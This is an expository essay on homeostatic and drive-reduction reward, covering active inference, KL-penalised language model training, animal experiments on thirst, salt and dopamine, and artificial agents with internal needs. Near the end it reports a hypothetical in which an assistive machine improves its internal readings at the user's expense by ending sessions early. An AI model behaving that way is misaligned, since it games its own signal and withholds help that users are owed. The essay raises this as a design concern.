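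This doesn't guarantee that the agent will match the target. Suppose the animal chooses between two actions, one that certainly keeps it awake and one that certainly puts it to sleep. Neither prediction is uncertain, so the entropy is zero and the divergence equals the surprise, which is 0.22 for staying awake and 1.61 for sleeping. An agent that always takes the action with the lower divergence will again never sleep. Da Costa and colleagues also allow an agent to choose at random, with each sequence of actions weighted by e raised to minus its expected free energy. The weights here are 0.8 and 0.2, so this agent matches the target. If a third action left the animal awake with probability 0.8 and asleep with probability 0.2, its divergence would be zero, and the agent that always minimises divergence would choose it too.

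### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent will also maximise an ordinary reward. They build a target distribution C from a reward R:

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers states with a higher reward. If being awake has a reward of 1 and being asleep has a reward of 0, then β = 1.39 gives the target of 80% awake and 20% asleep. At β = 5, the target is 99.3% awake. As β grows without limit, the share of C on the states with the highest reward approaches 100%.

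In that limit, they prove that the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, the agent picks the one with the greatest entropy of future states, which keeps more options open. The proof assumes a task of fixed length and an agent that knows how its actions change the probabilities of states. If the agent can't observe the state directly, the proof also assumes that it infers the probabilities of the hidden states exactly.

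A policy can do better than any fixed sequence of actions, because it can respond to what happens along the way. For example, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.7, or go through a door that leads at random to one of two rooms. Each room has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 in one room and nothing in the other, and the right button does the reverse. An agent that can see which room it is in will always press the correct button, so the door is worth 1. But a fixed plan, such as "door, then left button", is worth only 0.5, which is less than the guaranteed reward.

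Standard active inference scores fixed plans, so in the limit it takes the 0.7. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward when planning one step ahead, but not in general over longer horizons. They also prove that a newer version, sophisticated inference, maximises reward over any fixed number of steps. This version works backwards from the last step, assuming that the agent will choose the best action for its state at each point.

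Reward maximisation is thus the limiting case of active inference in which the target includes only the best states. This doesn't show that the two theories are equivalent. At β = 1.39, for example, the target is to sleep a fifth of the time, and no fixed reward for being awake or asleep can make that mixture the only optimum.

### Language models that stay close to a reference

Developers often train language models with an objective of the same kind. They start with a model that already writes fluently, keep a copy of it as a reference, and train the model to earn a reward for good answers. To stop it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for its divergence from the reference:

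average reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference

Here τ is the weight of the penalty. If R(y) is the reward for answer y and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives that answer, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ)

This is Da Costa and colleagues' target distribution with β = 1/τ, except that the reference model also weights each answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, which the reference gives equally often. The first has a reward of 1 and the second 0. With τ = 0.72, the best policy gives the first answer 80% of the time. Without the penalty, it would always give the first. If the reference gave the first answer only 10% of the time, the best policy would give it 31% of the time with the same rewards.

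The reference acts like a setpoint for the whole distribution of answers. If every answer earned the same reward, the best policy would match the reference exactly. Differences in reward move the model away from the reference, and it should settle where the gain in reward from moving further equals the added penalty for moving further from the reference.

We can also include the penalty in the reward for each answer, which becomes R(y) − τ ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y. The more often the model gives an answer, the smaller the reward for it. At the 80/20 policy, both answers have a reward of 0.66. If we froze the rewards there, every policy would have the same expected reward, as with the flat line for the target mean. The mixture is the unique best policy only because the rewards change with the model's probabilities.

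Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that reward maximisation is the wrong description of this kind of training. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. The mathematics supports them to the extent that the best policy is a specific distribution, and maximising the reward on answers alone could not single it out. But the training still follows the gradient of an expected score, so the learning process is still gradient ascent.

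Some newer methods train a model to match a target distribution. In *FlowRL* (2025), Xuekai Zhu and colleagues convert the rewards for a language model's solutions to reasoning problems into such a distribution, then train the model so that its solutions follow it more closely. They want the model to keep using less common valid solutions, which reward-maximising methods tend to neglect. By contrast, the targets used by Ávila Pires and colleagues concern how much reward the agent collects. An agent could meet a target of exactly three apples by taking the same route every time, and the target would give it no reason to try another.

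## Evidence from animals

Keramati and Gutkin's proof leaves open whether any real animal is rewarded for reducing its drive. To find out, researchers have looked at what animals will work for and how their brains respond when they get it.

### Hull's theory and the findings against it

Keramati and Gutkin built on Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. The theory explains why a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food and why the rat loses interest once it is full. But psychologists also found that some rewards met no need and that meeting a need was not always rewarding.

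Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrically stimulating certain brain regions reinforces rats' behaviour, though it meets no bodily need. Conversely, Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that food injected into a vein is not rewarding, even though it reduces the nutritional deficit as much as eating the same food does. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, add that animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs.

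Animals also act before they have any deficit. They eat and drink before they need to, shiver at a signal that predicts cold, and release insulin before a meal. Hull's theory can't explain this, because there is no drive to reduce yet, and shivering at a normal temperature moves the body away from its target.

Another objection was that people work for money, and animals for a light that predicts food, though neither the money nor the light reduces a need. Reinforcement learning easily explains this, since a state that leads to reward acquires value of its own. The other findings are harder to explain, and Keramati and Gutkin had to add an assumption about how an animal judges what it eats and drinks.

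### Water by mouth and water by tube

In 1969 David McFarland separated the experience of drinking from its effect on the body. He trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water delivered by mouth, then disconnected that key and gave them a yellow one. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount straight into the stomach, through a tube, for the other.

Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that got water by mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then stopped as their thirst went away. The animals with the tube never took up pecking the yellow key, although each peck would have relieved their thirst just as well. McFarland also split the water between the two routes, and the animals stopped pecking after the same total amount whatever the proportions. Water delivered to the stomach therefore ended their thirst without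 teaching them to peck.

Keramati and Gutkin explain this by basing the reward on an estimate. The animal uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to judge what a drink will do to its body. If K̂ is the estimated effect, the reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body changes by the true amount, K. Suppose the drive is the square of the deviation, and each peck delivers 1 unit of water to an animal that is 4 units short. The deficit falls to 3 units by either route. The reward is 16 − 9 = 7 if all the water passes through the mouth, 3.75 if half of it does, and zero if none does.

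In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that received half the water by mouth drank the same total as agents that received all of it by mouth, but pecked more slowly. They therefore predict that animals will become sated sooner when more of the water arrives by mouth. The model also reproduces the rise and fall in pecking at the yellow key. Pecking rises because the agent learns what the key does, then falls because the drive shrinks. A learner with a fixed reward for water would keep pecking, and a simple regulator that already had the right response would not show the gradual rise.

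The same assumption, that animals estimate the benefit of food from its taste, accounts for two of the findings against Hull. Saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the animal overestimate the benefit, and food infused into a vein is unrewarding because the animal doesn't taste it. The assumption also fits the immediate response of dopamine neurons to unexpected food, which comes long before digestion.

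But maximising reward keeps the body stable only if the animal's estimates of what food and drink do to its body are right on average. Keramati and Gutkin allow that these estimates could come from evolution or from learning. If an animal learns what a drink does to its body, saccharin should lose its appeal, and water through a tube should gain some. There is evidence for both corrections. A reviewer pointed Keramati and Gutkin to a 2012 paper by Beeler and colleagues, who found that taste without nutrition does not keep food reinforcing. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Grove and colleagues separated the effects of fluid in the mouth from its effects after absorption. The mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them.

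The estimate for water through a tube therefore can't always stay at zero, although it does in the simulation. This helps the theory by showing where accurate estimates could come from. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since one can attribute a lasting taste for saccharin to evolution and a fading one to learning.

### A learned defence against cooling

Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with ethanol daily, each time after the same distinctive cue, and took their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. On the first day the rats' temperature fell well below normal, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they presented the cue without ethanol, and the rats became warmer than normal. After four such sessions this warming had weakened, and when the rats received ethanol again, it cooled them more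 than it had before these sessions.

The rats had evidently learned to warm up before the ethanol. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could respond to the cue by starting a warming response or doing nothing. The ethanol came an hour later. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours, and the agents learned to warm up.

Some invented numbers show why. Let the drive be the size of the temperature deviation, and let γ be 0.9.

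| | Deviation after each step, in °C | Discounted sum of drives |
|---|---|---|
| Ethanol, no response | 0, −2, −1, 0 | 2.61 |
| Ethanol, warming response | +1, −1, 0, 0 | 1.9 |
| Warming response, no ethanol | +1, +1, +1, 0 | 2.71 |

The agent starts at its setpoint, so both options end in a loss when ethanol is coming, but warming up brings the smaller loss. An agent with γ below 0.62 would not warm up, because the immediate deviation would outweigh the later benefit. An agent that didn't discount would also have no reason to warm up.

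The simulation assumes that warming is an action the rat's body can try out, and that the rat can link it to its temperature hours later. The experiment doesn't show that rats learn by reward, since a regulator that learned to predict and cancel disturbances would show the same improvement and the same overshoot on the ninth day.

### Allostasis

The theory of allostasis, or predictive regulation, explains such behaviour without invoking reward. In the version that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, the brain predicts a demand and moves the setpoint to prepare for it. The cue would raise the rat's temperature setpoint by, say, 1 °C, and ordinary feedback would then warm the rat. If no ethanol followed, the rat would be too warm. Some neuroscientists compare this to controlling a limb, with the brain using an internal model to steer the body along a desired course.

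Keramati and Gutkin take allostasis to cover only reflexes, and propose a test on that basis. Their agent can learn any action that reduces future deviations, so an animal should be able to learn to press a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold. People certainly act in anticipation like this. *Re SMTM*, a blog post criticising a feedback theory of the whole brain, gives the example of not drinking now to avoid needing the toilet later. The person's bladder is still comfortable, so there is no error to correct yet.

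This is good evidence against a regulator that reacts only to present errors, but weaker evidence against allostasis, because its supporters could say that predictions guide voluntary actions too. Allostasis and reward learning would then predict similar behaviour, especially since a reward learner with a fixed setpoint can act as though the setpoint had moved.

### Overeating and oversized meals

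When eLife first rejected the 2014 paper, its editors pointed out that people and many animals overeat and take drugs, which hardly looks like homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding a term T to the reward for very palatable food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

For ordinary food, T is zero. If the drive is the square of the deviation, a positive T has the same effect on the reward for eating as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). With T = 4 and portions of 1 unit, an animal would eat as though its setpoint were 2 units higher. In the simulation, an agent that started 50 units short and ate ordinary food settled at its setpoint. One that ate palatable food with the same calories settled above it. Agents that could choose between the two preferred the palatable food.

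The formula also implies that, for the same T, a portion with more calories causes a smaller shift. Doubling the portion's calories to 2 units would reduce the shift in the apparent setpoint from 2 units to 1. Researchers could test this by changing a food's calories while keeping its taste the same.

Some biological evidence supports a term like T. Stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives dopamine, makes animals eat more high-fat food, and drugs that mimic dopamine can cause overeating long after energy needs are met. But because T doesn't depend on any deviation from the target, including it means that the reward for palatable food no longer measures only drive reduction, and maximising that reward no longer guarantees a stable body. Juechems and Summerfield concede more openly that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite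 of dessert on a full stomach.

Without T, the theory predicts that a meal far too large for the animal's deficit is a punishment, whereas models that multiply the deficit by the size of the meal predict that a hungry animal always finds a larger meal more rewarding. To test these predictions against each other, an experimenter would have to make sure the animal ate the whole meal. The animal would also need to know the meal's size in advance, because the reward depends on its estimate of that size.

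Keramati and Gutkin's model also predicts how an animal responds to an unannounced cut in portion size. Suppose an animal spends an hour pressing a lever for 1 g portions, which then shrink to 0.125 g. A regulator that presses whenever its level drops below a threshold would switch straight to a faster, steady rate. Keramati and Gutkin's agent waits for its usual interval, gets an eighth of the previous amount, and then presses in a burst to catch up before settling at the faster rate.

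They had offered a similar explanation for the burst of pressing that follows when rewards stop altogether. A reviewer objected that a mouse that presses ten times in two minutes is only two minutes hungrier at the end, so they dropped that section. The objection is convincing, because such a small change in hunger can't explain a large change in pressing.

### Hunger and thirst neurons

If drive reduction is rewarding, as Hull proposed, turning down the brain's hunger signal should be rewarding even without food. AGRP neurons in the hypothalamus become active when an animal is starving, and neuroscientists can switch them on and off in mice. Mice learned to avoid having these neurons activated, and preferred flavours and places they had experienced while the neurons were inhibited. They also learned to avoid activation of neurons that promote thirst.

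However, AGRP neurons rapidly become less active when a hungry mouse detects food, before it eats. If their activity were the drive to eat, detecting food would remove much of that drive and leave little for eating to reduce. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* therefore proposes that the motivation to eat outlasts the neurons' activity. When researchers stimulated the neurons before food was available, the mice came to prefer the flavours and foods that followed, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat a food.

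The two sets of results may be compatible, because one concerns effects during stimulation and the other concerns effects afterwards. A homeostatic learner could treat the sudden drop in neural activity at the sight of food as an early estimate of the meal's benefit. But Keramati and Gutkin's model doesn't include the lasting increase in the food's appeal, so a complete account would need to add it.

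These neurons also work differently from a thermostat's sensor. *Re SMTM* lists some of their connections. Ghrelin, a hormone from an empty stomach, excites them, while peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells inhibit them. They in turn affect hunger, pain tolerance and heat production. This is clearly feedback, but it is hard to say which part holds a setpoint or computes a deviation from it.

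### Dopamine and the state of the body

Many neuroscientists think brief bursts of dopamine signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Temporal-difference learning uses a similar quantity to update its estimates. If reward is drive reduction, these bursts should depend on the animal's bodily state.

Hormones that signal the body's energy state affect dopamine neurons. Ghrelin increases their activity, and leptin and insulin reduce it. In *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward*, Morville, Friston and colleagues describe cells that connect directly to dopamine neurons and lie in the same part of the hypothalamus as the AGRP neurons. They suggest that these cells adjust dopamine activity to the animal's predicted energy needs, though they prefer active inference as the explanation. *Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses*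 summarises evidence that food cues trigger more dopamine release in hungry animals than in sated ones, and that water cues trigger more when animals are deprived of water.

Salt provides a stricter test because rats with enough sodium dislike very salty water, but rats short of sodium seek out the same water. If reward is the drop in squared distance from the setpoint, a unit of salt gives a reward of 0 − 1 = −1 when the rat is at the setpoint and 9 − 4 = 5 when it is 3 units short.

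Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, depleted rats of sodium and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. Depletion changed the dopamine response to a salt solution, whatever the rat's earlier experience. The rats developed a dopamine response to a cue that predicted salt only after long experience of salt while they found it attractive. Once they had learned the cue, their response to it also depended on their sodium level. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, also found that a lack of sodium changed how rats' dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt.

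In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) applied the homeostatic model to dopamine responses that depend on sodium appetite and taste, using taste to estimate the benefit. The team included Gutkin and two of the researchers from the 2016 sodium experiment. Explaining known results supports the model, but less strongly than correctly predicting new ones would.

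Other results are harder to interpret. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution before choosing between them. Dopamine release fell for whichever the rats had just had. After they had filled up on food, it rose for the sugar solution. If both options only supplied calories, a full rat should value both less. The model can produce the rise if the solution meets a separate need, because satisfying one need then makes the other more rewarding to satisfy. For example, a rat that has just eaten may want the water in the solution. But the model is hard to disprove if theorists can add a new need after each result.

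The eLife reviewers also objected that the brain can monitor the body's condition without regulating it, so a dopamine response that depends on hunger doesn't prove a setpoint exists. They added that background dopamine rises during a meal and stays up, even though each further bite should bring less benefit. Keramati and Gutkin answered that their model covers only brief bursts of dopamine.

Recent studies have begun to examine several needs at once. Yoshida and colleagues list a 2025 preprint by Ozawa and colleagues among the studies that have observed competition between needs and modelled it with the homeostatic theory. Ozawa and colleagues found that the dopamine system's coding of value shifts with an animal's water and sodium balance. Such evidence is more informative than another demonstration that hunger increases the response to food, which almost every theory of motivation predicts.

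### Incentive salience

Incentive salience theory, associated with the psychologist Kent Berridge, separates "liking" a reward from "wanting" it. An animal learns how good something is, and its current bodily state raises or lowers how much it wants it. In the form that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, wanting equals the learned value times a factor that depends on the animal's bodily state.

The theory's best evidence comes from cues for salt. Rats avoid a cue once they have learned that it predicts an unpleasantly salty taste. If researchers then deplete the rats' sodium for the first time in their lives, the cue immediately becomes attractive, before the rats can learn that salt now tastes good (*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*). *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also treats rats' appetite for salt on first depletion as a good fit for incentive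 salience. *Neural correlates of water reward in thirsty Drosophila* (Lin, Owald and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar reversal in untrained fruit flies, which normally avoid water but seek it when thirsty.

The salt result rules out the simplest homeostatic learner, which stores a separate value for each combination of cue and bodily state and so has no useful value for a state it has never been in. But Keramati and Gutkin also describe a learner that stores which outcome follows each cue and calculates the reward from its current bodily state. This learner would revalue the cue at once, because its estimate of the reward from the same unit of salt rises from −1 to 5. To do this, it must already link a salty taste to sodium, whether through evolution or otherwise.

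Simple multiplication can't explain the attraction either, since a negative value multiplied by a positive factor stays negative. An incentive salience model needs a factor that can change sign, or a way to add to the learned value. The immediate attraction to the cue is also in some tension with Cone and colleagues' finding that dopamine responses to a salt cue take long experience to develop, though the immediate change in behaviour may not depend on those responses.

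A reviewer complained that Keramati and Gutkin had reinvented Berridge's theory of incentive salience. They replied that his theory can't explain the ethanol experiment, because the rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so its bodily state gives it no reason to warm up. This is a fair point about that experiment, although Berridge's theory was mainly meant to explain why rewards and their cues are attractive.

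Animals may also keep old values after their needs change. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that animals prefer foods they previously ate while hungry, even if they are full when they choose. This fits a stored record of past drive reduction better than a fresh calculation, which would give equally nutritious foods the same value. Together with the salt result, it suggests that animals use both stored values and fresh calculations.

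### Pleasures that correct nothing

*Re SMTM* objects to a broader claim, from the series of posts "The Mind in the Wheel", that pleasure or happiness comes from correcting an error. One can describe eating as correcting a lack of food, but saying that a beautiful view corrects a lack of beautiful views, or that a joke corrects a lack of laughter, explains nothing. The post instead describes pleasure as a signal that something good is happening, with the correction of a bodily imbalance as an important special case.

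Moods fit the error theory even less well. An angry person often looks for more reasons to be angry, whereas a regulator would act to reduce the anger. The series also suggested that people whose needs are always met may become depressed because they have few errors to correct. *Re SMTM* replies that depression often follows something going wrong, such as a death in the family. Drive-reduction reward doesn't support the suggestion either, because without discounting, getting hungry and then eating earns no net reward.

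Despite these objections, *Re SMTM* proposes an account close to Keramati and Gutkin's, in which homeostatic circuits contribute to the brain's reward signals and those signals teach an animal what to do. The disagreement is about whether all reward comes from such circuits, and Keramati and Gutkin don't claim that it does. They say their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a challenge.

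### From bodily needs to abstract goals

Juechems and Summerfield argue that nature provides nothing like the score in a video game, so people have to generate their own rewards. On their account, a person sets a goal, such as financial security or becoming a lawyer, and finds progress towards it rewarding. The goal acts as a setpoint, and a person with several goals tries to keep them in balance. A school student can decide to become a lawyer, then study for the exams that bring her closer to that goal, without comparing every possible future.

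Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that New York taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when there are plenty of customers. A driver who wanted the most money for his time would work longer on those days. Juechems and Summerfield concede that wealth in general is an awkward case for the idea that people aim for a target, since people who get richer often still want more.

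In one brain-imaging experiment, people made a series of independent gambles, so the amount they had already won didn't affect which choice was best. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, still tracked that amount. This shows that the brain keeps a running total, but not that it tries to keep the total at a target.

Juechems and his colleagues tested balance more directly with a virtual zoo. On each trial, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants. They were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Their choices depended about equally on the sizes of the offers and on which animal was in short supply. Activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex reflected how much a choice reduced the imbalance, whatever the total number of animals. Activity in another reflected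 the imbalance itself.

Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that lions and elephants were both converted into money, which limits what the study can show. The pay rule also made it profitable to balance the two. Someone with 2 lions and 6 elephants who cared only about money would choose 3 more lions over 5 more elephants, because the lions would raise the pay from 2 to 5 and the elephants wouldn't raise it. A better test would be to pay people for the total number of animals and see whether they still balanced the two.

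Juechems and Summerfield call for tasks in which people accumulate several kinds of asset. Such tasks could borrow the method for finding a controlled variable. If an experimenter gives someone unexpected progress towards one goal, the person should put less effort into that goal and more into the others. If the drive rises on both sides of the setpoint, as it does for food and water, a gain that takes the person well past the goal should be unwelcome. If people welcome the excess, the goal is more like a minimum than a setpoint.

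Social contact may be the easiest non-bodily need to start with, because animals need it too. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, who identified circuits in the hypothalamus that regulate social behaviour and appear to keep social contact in balance. If so, at least one non-bodily need has its own regulatory system.

The origin of a goal like becoming a lawyer is much harder to explain. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are steps towards simpler needs and others come from friends or advertising, but admit that they don't know how people arrive at such goals.

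## Artificial agents with internal needs

The designer of an artificial agent chooses its setpoint, so researchers don't have to infer it from behaviour. They can observe how the agent behaves when rewarded for staying near a target, then change the target or the reward and compare the results. Some AI safety researchers also hope that an agent with needs it can satisfy would be less dangerous than one that maximises an open-ended score.

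### Building the agent

The program gives the agent a few internal variables, such as energy and water, and lowers each slightly at every step. The agent observes these variables and its surroundings, and usually gets drive-reduction reward. A standard algorithm, such as Q-learning with a neural network, learns the policy. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used a grid world in which each variable falls by 0.004 per step, so one unit lasts 250 steps. The agent refills a variable by standing where its resource is plentiful, while the others keep falling.

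Agents with internal needs are older than deep learning. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that returned to a charging station when their batteries ran low. Laurencon and colleagues describe a later reinforcement learner by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto, whose reward was a weighted sum of its drives, with more weight on needs that were hard to satisfy in its environment. Laurencon and colleagues left these weights out of their own agent, because an agent that explores can learn for itself which resources are scarce. Their agent also gets tired, and when it is too tired it can't act until it has rested.

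In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and colleagues used deep learning to train agents with simulated bodies, some of which received camera images. The agents had to reach food to keep their energy up. According to the later review by Yoshida and colleagues, the agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of controlling their internal state.

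*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an agent from the same line of work that gets a homeostatic reward minus a penalty for moving. When the agent was rewarded only for capturing food, it did not keep its internal state steady. This is expected, because a fixed reward for food is the same whether the agent is full or hungry.

### Adding another agent's deficit to the drive

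Yoshida and Man (2025) asked in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* what would make such an agent help another. Their simplest task follows an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot get food for itself. Each agent's energy level is either High or Low. A High level drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent eats. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

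The Possessor's drive is the surprise of its energy level under a target distribution of 95% High and 5% Low, which makes the drive 0.05 when High and 3.0 when Low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- The Possessor's drive covers only its own energy, and it can't observe the Partner's.
- It can also observe the Partner's energy ("cognitive empathy").
- It can't observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counts towards its own ("affective empathy").
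- It has both the observation and the shared drive.

They trained each condition 20 times and measured how long both agents stayed alive, up to 2,000 steps. Without the shared drive, the Possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short, even when it could observe that the Partner was Low. With the shared drive, episodes became long. A Possessor that couldn't observe the Partner often passed food whether or not the Partner needed it, while one that could observe the Partner passed food more selectively.

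Observation alone fails because of how the reward works. Passing always risks lowering the Possessor's own energy, and the Partner's energy doesn't affect an uncoupled Possessor's reward. Such a Possessor also loses no reward when the episode ends, because once it is High and eating at every step, all its later rewards are zero.

Sharing the drive amounts to adding half of the Partner's reward to the Possessor's. Passing once to a Low Partner gives the Possessor a 10% chance of spending one step in the Low state, and keeps the Partner High for ten steps on average. A weight of a few per cent on the Partner's reward should therefore be enough to make passing the better policy. The experiment shows that a learner can find the helpful policy once the reward favours it, but doesn't explain why an agent's drive should include another's.

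Yoshida and Man then removed direct access to the Partner's energy. In a corridor with five positions, the Possessor had to fetch food at one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. Each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its energy. The Possessor trained a decoder on its own expressions and energy levels, then used it to estimate the Partner's energy. The table shows how many steps the pair survived, with 95% confidence intervals:

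| How the Possessor used the estimate | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Shared drive only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Energy falls by 0.003 per step in the corridor, and the episode ends if energy reaches −1. A Partner that starts at its setpoint of 0 and gets no food lasts 333 steps, so the pairs in the top row survived about as long as they would have without any help. Training the decoder clearly mattered when the Possessor used the estimate in both ways. With the shared drive only, the two intervals overlap too much to tell whether training mattered. The long survival with an untrained decoder surprised Yoshida and Man, who suggest that it may be related to energy being a continuous variable in this task.

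In a third task, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Only agents with a shared drive learned to help. In one recorded sequence, an agent carried a food pellet back to its immobilised partner.

### Internal needs alongside a task

In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) proposes that assistive machines monitor internal variables such as energy, motor strain and uncertainty. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal condition. One module would keep these variables within safe ranges, another would predict threats to them, and a third would guide exploration. In a dementia-care assistant, the variables could include an estimate of the user's confusion. If the machine predicted that continuing a task would worsen the confusion, it would simplify its instructions or postpone the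 task.

Candia-Rivera reports no experiments and describes the proposal as conceptual and architectural. The three modules together are claimed to achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, but this still needs to be tested. Candia-Rivera proposes comparing the full system with versions that have only one or two of the modules, while disturbing the machine and changing its environment. Without these comparisons, an improvement could come from any one module, and existing methods already offer something similar to each.

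In one version of the design, the reward is the task reward minus the internal cost multiplied by a fixed weight, λ. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from compensating for severe internal instability, but subtraction alone can't do that. If λ is 1 and a task gives a reward of 10 while adding 4 to the internal cost, the machine still gains 6 by continuing. A larger task reward would offset a larger internal cost. The design also includes a layer that should put stability first, but its formula is also a weighted sum, so stability takes priority only if the weights change soon enough.

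Candia-Rivera also warns that a machine might learn to improve its internal readings at the user's expense, for example by ending a session early because helping is a strain. Candia-Rivera suggests using internal signals to guide behaviour without optimising them, which is hard to reconcile with the version that includes the internal cost in the reward.

### Several needs in one number

The same problem of compensation arises for an agent with several needs. If the reward added up the stocks of food and water, a surplus of 8 units of food would cancel out a shortage of 8 units of water. A drive based on distance from a setpoint avoids this, because a surplus raises the drive just as a shortage does. But the formula for the drive must still specify how far an improvement in one need can make up for a decline in another.

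In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the exponent n, which applies to each deviation separately, determines which of two states is better. The outer root, 1/m, changes the size of the drive but never the order of two states. Suppose an agent can be 4 units short of both food and water, or 8 units short of one and on target for the other:

| Exponent n | Sum for 4 and 4 | Sum for 8 and 0 | Better state |
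|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 and 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | 512 | 4,096 | 4 and 4 |

The agent should neglect one need to satisfy the other when n is below 1. When n is above 1, it should attend first to the need with the larger shortage, giving that need more priority as n increases. The root still affects learning because it changes how much reward the agent gets for each improvement.

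A single learner that handles every need gets one combined reward, so it can't tell from the reward which needs changed. A meal that adds 3 gives the same reward as a trip that adds 4 for food and subtracts 1 for water. It also has to learn what to do in many combinations of needs. Four needs with ten levels each give 10,000 combinations, whereas a learner that handled only one need would have ten levels to learn.

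Dulberg and colleagues compared a single deep Q-learner with a group of four, one for each need. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received all the observations. Each learner in the group received a drive-reduction reward for its own need only. The program added up the four learners' values for each action and usually took the action with the highest total.

The single learner did better the longer it tried random actions at the start, up to 10,000 steps. The group matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one need determines the action, the other learners end up in places they wouldn't have chosen, and learn from them. The group also reached its setpoints sooner than the single learner, which overshot them first.

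In another test, they fixed one variable at 20 halfway through training, although its setpoint was 5, and watched the other three. The group kept those three steady, but the single learner's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

This result may say more about the reward than about having separate learners. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2. For one need, the drive is then the square of the deviation, so making up a shortage of 1 unit earns a reward of 1. For the single learner, the variable stuck 15 units above its setpoint stays inside the root, and making up the same shortage earns

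√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) = 0.002

The fault made the single learner's reward for looking after another need about 450 times smaller but did not change the separate learners' rewards. With m = 1 and n = 2, the single learner's reward would equal the sum of the separate rewards. Repeating the test with those exponents would show how much of the advantage comes from using separate learners rather than from the fault.

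In a longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues found that the advantages held in changing environments and that the group coped better as the number of needs increased.

Adding up separate values has its own weakness, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars pointed out in 2003. Each Q-learner estimates an action's value as if it alone will choose all the later actions. Suppose food lies one step to the left and water one step to the right, each is worth 1, and taking one removes the other. Going left is worth 1 to the food learner and nothing to the water learner, and the reverse holds for going right, so either move has a total value of 1. With γ = 0.9, waiting for a step is worth 0.9 to each learner, because each estimate assumes the agent will go to that learner's reward on the next step. Waiting therefore has a total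 value of 1.8, and the agent never moves. Russell and Zimdars solved this by having each learner estimate values for the actions the whole agent takes.

### The case for a best zone

Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that needs of this kind would also make AI systems safer. The standard worry is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because each one raises its score. If the goal is a stock of 100 paperclips, the 101st lowers the score. Pihlakas proposes giving an AI many such goals, each with a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from its target, so that the AI can't make up for neglecting one goal by overdoing another.

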